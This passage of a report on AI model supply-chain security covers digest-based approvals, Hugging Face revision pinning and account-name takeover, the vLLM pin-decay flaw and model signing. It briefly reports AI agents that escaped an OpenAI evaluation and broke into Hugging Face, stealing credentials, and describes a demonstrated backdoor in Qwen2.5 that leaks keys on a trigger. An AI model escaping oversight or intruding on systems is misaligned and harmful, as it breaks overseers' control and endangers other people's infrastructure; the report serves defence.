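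Apollo's advice therefore concerned different weights from the ones Anthropic released. It isn't a verdict on the released Claude Opus 4, and a clean result on an early snapshot wouldn't have cleared a later one either. The card identifies Apollo's version only as "an early snapshot". A digest for that snapshot and another for the release would have distinguished the two, but showing whether the fix worked would still take a new test on the final version.

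This gap matters most when the tested version looks better than the released one, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard.

### When a changed file needs a new approval

The best argument for tying approvals to digests is that anyone with the files can check a digest. No one has to trust the developer's account of which version it tested, or argue about whether two versions are "basically the same". The practical drawback is that if every new digest needs a full review, correcting a spelling mistake in a licence file could trigger weeks of testing. Developers might then put off useful repairs, including security fixes, or approve changes without reading them.

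The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it deserves a review. Moonshot's repairs to Kimi K2's template made a large difference, while the complete rewrite of Kimi K3's made almost none. Lawmakers and laboratories have tried to separate important changes from trivial ones with tests such as "substantial modification", but these tests differ a good deal in what they measure.

| Rule | Change that triggers a new assessment or new duties |
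|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | One that the original assessment did not plan for, and that affects legal compliance or alters the system's purpose |
| European Commission guidelines of 2025, for companies that modify another provider's general-purpose model | Further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute |
| California, New York and Illinois | A "substantial" one, by a criterion that each developer sets |
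| Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | New conditions of use that make the old reports inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large rise in capability |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a fixed threshold leaves little to dispute. A compute threshold works reasonably well for the Commission's purpose, which is to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties. It would be a bad test of whether an approval still holds, because editing a chat template uses no training compute and a backdoored template would therefore pass.

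Criteria based on an update's effects, such as OpenAI's, target the right thing but are partly circular, because a developer can't know that an update has unexpectedly raised a model's capabilities until somebody has tested it. In practice, this means running quick tests on every update and a full assessment only when the quick tests show something. This is sensible if the quick tests cover the kind of harm that the change could cause.

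The American approach lets each developer choose a criterion that suits its models, which is useful while nobody knows which criterion is best. But developers also have a reason to choose a lenient one, since it lets them avoid writing a new report. Publishing the criterion helps somewhat, because outsiders can object to a weak one, and in Illinois an auditor will be able to check whether the developer followed it.

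A digest is still necessary under all of these tests, because identifying a change and reviewing it are separate jobs. Every changed file can get a new digest and a new approval record, while the amount of testing depends on the change. Suppose the publisher of heron-chat corrects a spelling mistake in the template's default instructions. A reviewer compares the two versions, runs a short set of tests and signs an attestation for the new manifest. The attestation also names the old digest, describes the edit and explains why the reviewer relied on the earlier results. The review might take an hour. The promotion gate then admits the new files because someone has approved them, whether or not the change was substantial.

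The publisher can also decide in advance how to treat some changes. The EU's test for high-risk systems already allows this, since a change that the original assessment planned for does not count as substantial. An approval could allow corrections to documentation without new tests but require tests for any edit to the template, tokenizer or code. Changes to weights would always go back to the review board. The categories should be based on what a file does, which its name may not reveal.

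Even if each of ten updates differs only trivially from the one before, the tenth might behave quite differently from the version the board tested. Anthropic's old six-month limit addressed this by requiring a new assessment once enough fine-tuning had accumulated. An approval record can do something similar if each new entry names both the previous release and the last fully tested digest, and reviewers compare the new files with both.

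## Hugging Face repositories: moving branches and reused names

An organisation that has approved "Llama 3.1-405B", the kind of name the EU's form asks for, still has to download the model's files, usually from Hugging Face. The site keeps each model in a repository named by the owner's account and then the model. If a company called heron-lab published the fictitious heron-chat there, the repository would be heron-lab/heron-chat. A download request can also include a revision, which is a branch, a tag or a commit.

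### From a name to a set of files

A branch points to the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward with each new commit. A tag stays on one commit unless the publisher moves it. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. Stanford's CoreNLP repository has tags such as 4.2.2 and 4.3.0 for its stable versions, while the history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a series of commits that edit the documentation, the tokenizer and the configuration file.

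The Hub, as Hugging Face calls its collection of repositories, answers a request in four steps.

1. It finds the repository with the requested name, following a redirect if the owner has moved the model to another account.
2. It looks up the revision to get a commit. If the request gives no revision, the Hub uses the branch called main, so the user receives whatever is newest at that moment.
3. It reads the commit's list of files.
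4. It sends the files. Git holds small ones, such as the configuration and chat template, directly. For a large file Git has only a pointer, and the Hub uses the SHA-256 digest in the pointer to find the file in separate storage.

Most people make these requests through Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models. The calls below request heron-chat with no revision specified, by tag, and by commit.

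```python
from_pretrained("heron-lab/heron-chat")

from_pretrained("heron-lab/heron-chat", revision="v1.0")

from_pretrained("heron-lab/heron-chat",
                revision="6f1d0c9be27a4835d1e09b7c52fa3468cd7e1b90")
```

On the day of the approval, a call with no revision, a call with the tag v1.0 and a call with the commit could all load the same files. If the publisher then edited the chat template on the main branch, the call with no revision would load the edited template the next time it ran. The call with the tag would do the same if the publisher also moved v1.0 to the edited version. The call with the commit would load the original files or stop with an error. It's best to use the full commit identifier, because someone could give a branch or tag the same name as a shortened one.

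Git computes commit identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function with a 160-bit output, written as 40 hexadecimal characters. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Their method requires creating both files together, so an outsider can't use it to find a substitute for something already published. A dishonest publisher could in principle prepare a harmless version and a harmful one in advance, though Git has since added a check that detects files made by the known methods. The pointers to large files contain SHA-256 digests, but the commit identifier covers those pointers only through SHA-1. An approval meant to protect against the publisher as well as outsiders should therefore include a manifest of SHA-256 digests alongside the commit identifier.

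### How often the files change

Publishers often change model files but rarely show it in the name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,282,874 file changes across 52,227 language-model repositories. Of these changes, 40.87% were to model files, which hold the weights, 34% were to data and configuration files, and about 11% were to documentation. Repositories whose model files changed had an average of 12 such changes.

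These counts are two years old, and they overstate the number of new versions because replacing a model stored in seven shards changes seven files at once. Ajibode and colleagues detected new weights by comparing the files' hashes, and they accept that a different hash need not mean a noticeable difference in behaviour. Even so, a user who downloads from the main branch cannot tell from the repository's name that the weights are new.

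Only 3,471 of the repositories, or 6.6%, had version numbers in their names. The true share must be somewhat higher, because the script searched for "v" followed by a number and would have missed a name like ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1. Ajibode and colleagues also sorted a sample of 384 names by hand and found 148 different naming patterns. Some names gave the original model and its size, and others were descriptions such as "my_awesome_qa_model".

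A version number in a name is also hard to interpret. Major versions (v1, v2) averaged 31 changes and minor ones (v1.1, v1.2) averaged 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly between them. A reviewer therefore can't assume that v1.1 is a small fix that needs only a light check. Many publishers put each new version in a separate repository with the version number in its name, but the files in it can still change afterwards.

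Tags could help, but few publishers seem to use them. Castaño and colleagues collected over 200,000 commits and 1,200 releases (versions the publisher had tagged) from more than 50,000 models, or roughly one release for every 170 commits. An approver who wants a more stable reference than the main branch will often have to use a commit because there is no tag.

### Taking over a deleted account's name

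Another weakness of a bare repository name is that the account name before the slash can pass to a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 found that once an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name, create a repository with the old model's name and receive the requests meant for the original.

If heron-lab closes its account, programs that load heron-lab/heron-chat stop with a "not found" error, which at least gives users a reason to investigate. If an attacker then registers heron-lab and uploads a different model as heron-chat, the programs start working again, but with the attacker's files.

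Users don't get even that warning when a model is transferred. If a company called Tern buys heron-lab and moves the model to tern/heron-chat, the Hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so nobody has to edit their code. If Tern then deletes the heron-lab account, the redirect keeps working until somebody else registers heron-lab and uploads a model called heron-chat. The Hub then sends that model instead. SC Media noted that this route is less likely to arouse suspicion because there is no downtime.

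Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. Its catalogue lets customers deploy Hugging Face models, and a green tick marks the ones that Google has verified it can deploy. Several models with a tick belonged to Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects back to an attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

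The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model and, through them, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration. Google's data science site, Kaggle, also listed models with reclaimable names, but the researchers don't describe an attack through it. People who deploy from such catalogues may never visit Hugging Face, so they are unlikely to notice that the original owner has gone.

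Saraf and Balassiano then searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face and found thousands of projects that referred to names someone could claim. Some of these names were default settings, so a user who had never chosen a model could still load one from an attacker. The researchers selected projects by whether the owner's name was free, which doesn't show how many had pinned a commit, so the number open to attack could be much smaller.

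Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This mostly fixes the problem, though an attacker who registered a name within hours of its deletion might still succeed before the next scan. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no fix by either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

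Hugging Face could prevent most of these takeovers by retiring the names of deleted accounts. GitHub does this for popular projects. If a repository was cloned more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account, nobody can create another repository with the same account and repository names. Security researchers have bypassed GitHub's rule more than once, but it stops the simplest version of the attack. The drawback is that newcomers can't take retired names, even though nobody is using them.

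### What a pinned commit prevents

Pinning protects against a takeover. A program that requests commit 6f1d0c9b… from the attacker's new heron-lab/heron-chat gets an error, because that repository has a different history and doesn't contain the commit. The attacker might copy the original history to make the repository look genuine, then add a malicious commit to the main branch. Programs that don't specify a revision would load the malicious version, but the pinned program would still get the original files.

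If a production service won't start because a revision is missing, an engineer can get it running in a minute by deleting the revision from the call, but the service will then load the attacker's newest files. A missing commit should therefore block the deployment until somebody has found out what happened to the repository.

Pinning also works only where the user controls the request. A customer who picks a model from a cloud catalogue depends on the revision the provider chose, and may be unable to specify another. Even when users load the model themselves, their software can pin some of its files and miss others, as vLLM did in 2026.

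Pinning also relies on Hugging Face's servers to return the correct files. If an intruder replaced a weight file in storage, a user requesting a pinned version would not detect the change unless their software recomputed the downloaded file's digest and compared it with the expected one.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems. They uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's processing machines run their code, then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters. With that access, they might have been able to alter the models that other people download.

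Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. It released a more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the intruders read five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity challenges, but customers' models were not affected. The intruders also gained write access to Hugging Face's own source code, but a review found no unauthorised commits, and the published packages matched their expected digests.

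The evidence for the packages is better than the evidence for the models, because comparing a package with its expected digest directly tests whether anyone has changed it. For the models, the July disclosure doesn't specify whether "no evidence of tampering" rests on an equally thorough check of the stored files or on a search of access logs. Nothing suggests that the disclosure is wrong, but it is the victim's own account, and noze pointed out that no independent forensic investigator had confirmed it.

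Anyone who had stored the SHA-256 digests of an approved model before July could check it independently by downloading the same commit again, recomputing the digests and comparing them. Users who had recorded only the model's name had no earlier digests to compare. Storing the digests outside Hugging Face matters because an intruder who can replace a file might also be able to replace the digest displayed beside it.

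### Missed fixes and deleted commits

A drawback of pinning is that users can miss later repairs. Someone who pinned Kimi K2 on 14 July 2025 would have missed the tokenizer and template repairs that Moonshot made over the next four days. The pinned program would have kept using the old files, with no warning that newer ones existed. Users can also miss security repairs this way, such as when a publisher removes a file that can execute code as it loads.

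Someone therefore has to watch the repository and decide which commits to accept. A reviewer can manage this for the template, configuration and code, because Git shows which lines changed. When the weights change, Git shows only a new digest and perhaps a new file size, so the reviewer has to rely on the publisher's explanation and on new tests.

A pinned commit can also become unavailable if the owner deletes the repository or makes it private. Hugging Face also lets owners compress a branch's history into a single new commit, which is convenient after hundreds of small uploads but can't be undone. A pin to one of the old commits may then fail even though the current files are identical. Owners can also permanently delete large files to free up storage. This affects every commit that refers to those files, so a commit can keep its configuration and template but lose its weights.

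In August 2024 Runway, a company that makes AI video and image tools, removed its models from Hugging Face, including its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Programs that loaded the model from Runway's repository stopped working unless they already had the files. Pinning a commit didn't help, because the commit could no longer be fetched. Other users uploaded copies under a different account, and anyone switching to one of those had to decide whether it was the same model. They could check by comparing the copy's digest with one recorded from the original, but if they had no recorded digest, they had to trust whoever had made the copy.

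### Keeping a local copy

The usual protection against disappearing commits is a mirror, a copy of the repository that the organisation keeps on its own storage. Saraf and Balassiano recommend mirrors for sensitive and production systems, after thorough scanning and verification of the files. A mirror also removes the dependence on account names, because the production system no longer fetches anything from Hugging Face.

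To mirror heron-chat, a team would download the files at the full commit identifier and compute a manifest. It would compare the digests of the weight shards with those in the publisher's pointers to confirm that the download is complete and undamaged. The review board would then test these files and approve the manifest. Production machines would load from the mirror with access to Hugging Face switched off, so that a call missing its revision fails during testing instead of fetching new files unnoticed.

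The approval record should keep both the original commit identifier and the manifest's digest. An ordinary download omits the Git history, so nobody can recompute the commit identifier from the downloaded files. Reviewers can use the identifier to trace the copy to its source and find later changes. The promotion gate can check the copy against the manifest even if the original repository no longer exists.

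Storing a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive, and an organisation may need to keep old versions to roll back or investigate an incident. If the mirror stores files by digest, it needs only one copy of each shard that stays the same between versions, so a release that changes only the template adds just a few kilobytes.

A mirrored model stays available even after its publisher withdraws it. If heron-lab withdrew heron-chat because of a dangerous flaw, the promotion gate would keep admitting the mirrored copy because its digest still matched a valid approval. The organisation needs a way to cancel that approval and someone assigned to read the publisher's announcements. It also has to prevent staff from overwriting the mirrored files under the same folder name, which would recreate the moving branch problem on its own servers. Updates should go into a new location with a new manifest,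 so the old files remain available until the board has approved their replacements.

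## A pinned deployment that loaded unpinned files: the vLLM flaw of 2026

A user who asks for a model by its full commit identifier still depends on the serving program to request every file at that commit. In June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed that their program sometimes failed to do so. They called the flaw "artifact pin decay", and it is listed as CVE-2026-47155 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

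The security company Corgea has republished the developers' advisory as *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights*. The advisory sets out the rule that vLLM should have followed. When an operator (whoever runs the server) pins a model to a revision, that revision should govern every file that vLLM loads as part of the model, including code, configuration, processors and all of the weights. The only exception is a file with its own separate pin that vLLM enforces.

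Code sometimes needs a separate pin because a model's configuration can point to Python files in a different repository. A commit identifier from the model's repository doesn't refer to any commit in the other one, so vLLM has a `--code-revision` setting in addition to `--revision`.

### Where vLLM lost the pin

vLLM fetches a model's files through many separate calls to Hugging Face's software, and any call that omits the revision returns the file from the default branch, usually main. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM left out the operator's choice for several kinds of file.

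| File that escaped the pin | What a change on the default branch could do |
|---|---|
| Python code in another repository | Run new instructions on the server |
| A GGUF file (a format that packs a model into one file) requested by its own path | Replace the model's weights |
| The image processor of Kimi-K2.5, a Moonshot model | Convert the same picture into different numbers |
| Extra weights of BGE-M3, a model for search engines | Change how well documents seem to match a query |
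| The speech component of Kimi-Audio, another Moonshot model | Convert the same recording into different numbers |

The Python code could do the most damage. A model's configuration can contain an `auto_map` entry, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes an earlier flaw in which vLLM fetched and ran code from whatever repository that entry named. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, which covers another earlier flaw, says such code runs as the server starts, before it handles any request. An operator who had reviewed the code at one commit and set `--code-revision` to match could therefore have run a later, unreviewed version.

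In the GGUF case, the unpinned file was the model itself. This affected operators who requested a single file by repository and file name, a common way to fetch a quantized copy.

### Kimi-Audio, step by step

The advisory's main example is Kimi-Audio, which accepts speech as well as text. It processes speech with part of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The repository moonshotai/Kimi-Audio-7B-Instruct keeps the Whisper files in a subfolder, whisper-large-v3, so anyone who reviewed the whole repository at one commit also reviewed those files.

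Suppose an operator approved a commit and then started an affected version of vLLM with `--revision` set to it.

1. vLLM loaded the main weights at the approved commit.
2. It also needed Whisper's configuration, which gives the dimensions of the speech component. That call had no revision, so the configuration came from the default branch.
3. vLLM's code for Kimi-Audio listed the Whisper weights as a second source, with the revision set to `None`.
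4. The loader kept the approved commit for the main weights but followed the listing for the second source. The Whisper weights therefore came from the default branch as well.
5. vLLM combined the two sets of weights and began serving the model. The operator's settings still showed only the approved commit.

This did no harm while the subfolder on the default branch matched the one in the approved commit. If Moonshot had updated the Whisper files, a server that fetched them afterwards would have received the new ones, so two servers with identical settings, started a week apart, could have run different models.

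vLLM's source code shows how far such a change would reach. Whisper converts a recording into 50 sets of numbers per second, and vLLM joins these in groups of four. A small network, the projector, converts each group from 5,120 numbers to the 3,584 that the language model expects. vLLM adds the result to the numbers for a placeholder in the text, multiplies the sum by √2 and passes it to the language model. Everything the language model receives from a recording has therefore gone through Whisper first.

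The projector is among the main weights, so it would have stayed at the approved commit while Whisper moved to a newer one. The server would have run an old projector with a new Whisper, a pair that might never have appeared together in any commit. Text requests don't use Whisper, so a quick test with typed questions would not have revealed the mismatch.

Rolling back would have caused a similar problem. If the operator had returned to an older commit after users complained, the main weights would have gone back but Whisper would have stayed at the newest version. An investigator who later downloaded the recorded commit to reproduce the fault would have been testing a different model from the one users had complained about.

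### No known attack

The advisory contains no claim that anyone tampered with a real model, that a stranger could run code on a server without logging in, or that the flaw bypassed vLLM's setting for refusing remote code. The official record, MITRE's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026), includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 23 June, the day after the record appeared.

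The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 (medium) in the record. The potential effect on integrity is high, but so is the difficulty of an attack, presumably because an attacker would first have to change a file in a repository that the model uses. The score measures the danger from attackers, but an approval can also fail without one, since a routine update from Moonshot would have been enough to put unreviewed files into a pinned deployment.

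### The repair and what it left to operators

Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw by passing on the operator's revision. For Kimi-Audio's Whisper weights, the change is a single value:

```python
revision=None                                  # before
revision=vllm_config.model_config.revision     # after
```

Operators could easily have missed the repair. The release notes for vLLM 0.22.0, which cover 459 commits from 230 contributors, don't describe it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) dates the advisory to 10 June.

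Upgrading doesn't show what a server loaded in the past. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) lists every version from 0.1.0 up to the fix as affected, but that range was generated automatically, and version 0.1.0 came out before Kimi-Audio existed. To find out what a server loaded, an operator can look up when it started and check the repository's history for changes to the Whisper subfolder between the approved commit and that date. If there were none, the server loaded the approved files. Hugging Face's download cache can also help, because it keeps the files from each commit in a separate folder.

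Repairing individual calls may not be enough, because the same call can lose more than one setting. OSV's *vLLM's hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25 bypasses user security opt-out* (2026) describes a flaw from March 2026 in which vLLM allowed remote code for two models even when the operator had forbidden it. One of the faulty lines, which OSV quotes, loaded Kimi-K2.5's image processor and also lacked a revision. The developers fixed the permission in version 0.18.0 but did not add the revision until 0.22.0.

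A safer design would look up the commit once, at the start, and send every download through one function that rejects any request without a commit. A contributor who forgot the revision would then get an error the first time they tested a new model. This matters in a project the size of vLLM, where 63 of the contributors to version 0.22.0 were new. The drawback is that some models need files from other repositories, and each of those would need its own explicit pin.

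### Signatures that leave files out

Signatures can have the same gap. A valid signature protects only the files the signer included (usually through a manifest), and publishers may treat templates and settings as minor text files that don't need signing. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue that developers routinely verify weights and programs but leave these text files weakly protected. Their tests on fifteen language and vision models showed that changing these files could alter what users saw while the weights stayed the same.

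Signing only the weights and programs did not prevent this, but signing the full bundle would. The results from Arif and colleagues show that describing a release as "signed" is incomplete without a list of the signed files. They don't show how common partial signing is, because the team chose it as a test condition and did not survey publishers.

In the vLLM flaw, the commit identifier covered every file in Kimi-Audio's repository, but the serving program failed to apply it to all of them. With partial signing, the list of signed files is incomplete before anyone downloads the model. An approver therefore has to check that the identifier covers the whole release set and that the server loads only files from that set.

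### Checking the loaded files at start-up

An operator can catch both problems by comparing the files a server has loaded with the approved manifest. Suppose heron-server, the fictitious serving program from earlier, has a flaw like vLLM's. The operator pins heron-chat to its approved commit, but heron-server requests the chat template and generation settings without a revision. The publisher has edited the template on the main branch and added a settings file since the approval. A start-up check would produce this list, again with fictitious digests.

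| File | Digest in the approved manifest | Digest of the loaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 4be1…09d7 | 4be1…09d7 | Match |
| config.json | a07c…5e12 | a07c…5e12 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 91f3…c8aa | 2d6e…7b40 | Wrong file |
| generation_config.json | None | c3d0…61fe | Not approved |

heron-server should refuse to start and report the two failures. A log that recorded only the requested commit would look perfectly normal. The check works without anyone knowing which call lost the revision, so it would also catch flaws that nobody has found yet.

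The server has to compute each digest from the bytes it loads, which takes a little time for large models. A modern processor core can compute SHA-256 at roughly 2 gigabytes per second, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take one core about 13 minutes. Sixteen cores could finish in under a minute if the disk could supply data that fast.

The comparison should also look for files that are in the manifest but were never loaded. If the manifest includes a chat template and the server never loaded one, the server may have used a built-in default. The server doesn't need to load some files, such as the licence, so the manifest should mark the ones it does need.

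Arif and colleagues propose a similar check for the text files around a model. Their tool compares the live file with a trusted digest, blocks it if they differ, and keeps a record for audits. To avoid false alarms, it ignores comments and differences in spacing. They acknowledge that a check that ignores too much could let a meaningful edit through. Comparing the exact bytes seems safer for chat templates, because a space or line break in a template can end up in the text the model receives. The tool also needs a trusted copy to compare against, which open-source projects don't always provide.

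The weakest part of a start-up check is the list of loaded files. If heron-server builds the list itself, a programmer who forgot the revision in one call might also forget to record that file. Linux can provide an independent list by logging every file that a program opens. Alternatively, the operator can load everything from a local mirror with no network access. This would have avoided the Kimi-Audio problem, because the Whisper files would have come from the same folder as the main weights. Code in another repository would have failed to load, and the operator would have learned that it was missing from the approved set.

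A server can also load files after it starts. Corgea lists a later vLLM flaw that let a user's request choose the code revision, which allowed remote code execution. The operator can block such downloads or run the same comparison on each new file before the server uses it.

The start-up record should also include the digest of the serving program and any settings the operator gave it. vLLM 0.21 and 0.22 could load different Whisper weights from the same command, so the model's commit alone would not have been enough to determine what a server was running.

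## Signed models: the OpenSSF format and NVIDIA's catalogue

If an operator makes the manifest for a start-up check from a downloaded copy of the model, the check can show that the server loaded the same files again, but not that the publisher released them. The publisher can provide that evidence by signing its own manifest, and there has been a standard way to do this since 2025.

The standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, the group behind SLSA. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, led the work. They announced version 1.0 of the software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and described the file format that June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

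### How a publisher signs a model

To sign the fictitious heron-chat, its publisher would run one command on the model's folder. The software then works through four steps.

1. It computes a digest for each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2, another hash function, as the choices.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a manifest, in the in-toto format that attestations also use.
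3. It signs the manifest once. The publisher can use a private key, a certificate issued within its own organisation, or a short-lived Sigstore certificate tied to a login. The version described in *model-signing 1.1.1* also works with keys stored on a hardware device.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a separate file called a bundle, typically model.sig. The model's own files don't change, so the method works for any model format.

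A user who downloads heron-chat and its bundle runs a second command, which checks the signature and the signer, then compares the files on disk with the manifest. Verification fails if any file has changed, is missing or has been added.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. A signature made on release day protects the files only from then on. CoSAI suggests that developers sign when training ends and again at release, which would let an auditor check that the published weights are the ones that came out of training.

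### What the verifier must know in advance

The bundle includes the signer's certificate, but the user has to know beforehand whose signature to expect, because an attacker could alter heron-chat and sign the result under another name. To check a model signed with a private key, the user needs the publisher's public key. For one signed with an organisation's certificate, the user needs the root certificate used to verify that certificate. For Sigstore, the user must supply both the signer's account and the login provider that confirmed it.

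IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore. Its verification instructions give an IBM email address as the signer and IBM's own login service as the identity provider. The address is in lower case in the text but has capitals in the command, so a verifier that compares addresses case-sensitively would accept only one of the two versions.

Users check NVIDIA's signatures with a certificate they download from the company's servers. As with digests, keeping a trusted copy elsewhere is safer than downloading the certificate again with every model.

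The user also has to know which files the signature leaves out. The software ignores Git's own files by default, and it can't include the bundle because a signature can't cover itself. Signers and verifiers can exclude other paths by name. Sigstore's *Releases* also lists an option to accept files that aren't in the manifest, but this would let through an unapproved settings file like the one added to heron-chat. NVIDIA's *signing agent skills*, which applies the same format to add-on instructions for AI agents, advises against using the option for production releases unless there is a documented reason.

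### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the largest user of OMS. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on each model's page, and users can download the bundle and verify it. The post also describes signing as part of publishing "all NVIDIA-hosted models", which could include more models if the catalogue also hosts other companies' models. Users should therefore check that the version they want is signed.

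IBM's signatures are also available now, though IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

It is less clear whether Google's Kaggle now signs ordinary uploads. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the partners "integrated OMS into major model hubs", naming NGC and Kaggle, but then describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, and recorded the event in Sigstore's public log. This is a good design because model authors don't have to learn a new tool.

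Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building OMS into PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main programming libraries for training models, so that saving a model would also sign it. Neither library had this feature when the developers launched version 1.0.

Nobody seems to have published a count of OMS-signed models on Hugging Face. The closest measurement is older and covers signed Git commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair et al., 2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face commits were sound. A signature can fail for innocent reasons, such as an expired key or a public key that the signer never published. Even a sound signature covers only the changes in one commit, and the next commit may be unsigned.

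The same study compared Hugging Face with three software registries to find out what makes people sign. Nearly all packages on Maven, a registry for Java software, had signatures because Maven requires them. Every signature on Docker Hub, a registry for container images, was valid because the site provides its own signing tools. News of major cyberattacks had no measurable effect on signing. This suggests that requiring signatures or building a signing tool into Hugging Face would improve signing more than further warnings about tampered models.

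### Models without a signature

An organisation that accepted only signed models could not use many open-weight models. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on this problem, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises. They advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that they have the published files before testing how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

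The order makes sense because a test can easily miss a planted fault. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran in a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong. A user with a trustworthy record of the original model's digests could have detected the change immediately by comparing them with the altered copy's.

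An organisation can reduce the risk from an unsigned model by downloading it from the publisher's own repository, recording the files' digests and comparing them with the digests of copies obtained elsewhere. It can then sign a manifest itself. This signature would show only which files the organisation received and when, so it should still record the missing publisher signature as an open risk.

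### Where a server can check a signature

A signature has no effect unless the server checks it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the OMS tools leave enforcement to the user. To address this, Sigstore offers the model validation operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, and the operator can stop a pod from starting if its model fails the check.

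An engineer first specifies where the model and its bundle are and whose signature to accept, then adds a label to the pod. When Kubernetes creates the pod, the operator inserts a small program that runs before the model server and verifies the files. If verification fails, the server never starts. The main weakness is that a pod without the label starts unchecked. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. Sigstore described the operator as an early alpha version, and it could check only models already on a storage volume attached to the pod.

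Organisations can set rules that Kubernetes applies when it decides whether to admit a pod, but many servers download the model after the pod has been admitted. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach servers in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. Whether an admission rule can guarantee which model files arrive depends on the delivery route.

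| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can an admission rule fix the files? |
|---|---|---|
| As a container image that Kubernetes runs or attaches to the pod | Kubernetes's own image software | Yes, if the request gives a digest |
| As a container image that KServe downloads (under review in July 2026) | KServe's download program | No |
| As separate files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | KServe's download program | No |

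Most organisations use separate files. An admission rule can check the address in the request, but the files at that address may change before the download starts. The download program is the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte, so Kliukovkin proposed that it check the files. The service's operator would specify an expected digest, a required signer or both.

In the proposal's "enforce" mode, the server does not start if the check cannot succeed for any reason, including a missing bundle. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could alter a model, delete its bundle and have the model pass as merely unsigned. However, this strictness also lets the same attacker keep the server from starting. A "warn" mode records the failure and starts the server anyway, which helps an organisation find its unsigned models before it turns on enforcement but offers no protection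 until then. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin's study appeared in July 2026.

Even strict signature checking accepts anything the expected signer has ever signed. An attacker could replace heron-chat v1.1 with v1.0, which has a valid signature and perhaps a known flaw. Kliukovkin's proposal would therefore also check the model's name and, where available, its version. Checking against an expected digest is stronger because it accepts only one release. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only for users who insist on a signature. Even then, the distributor could supply an old version.

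The files can also change after the check. KServe gives the model server read-only access to them, but other containers in the same pod may still be able to overwrite them. If only the model server restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the check again.

### The cost of hashing large models

Kliukovkin timed three ways of delivering the same files and found that a server can compute the digests with almost no delay if it does so during the download rather than afterwards. A 140-gigabyte model, about the size of one with 70 billion parameters, took 37 minutes to download without a check. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it after the download increased the total by 53.4%, to 57 minutes.

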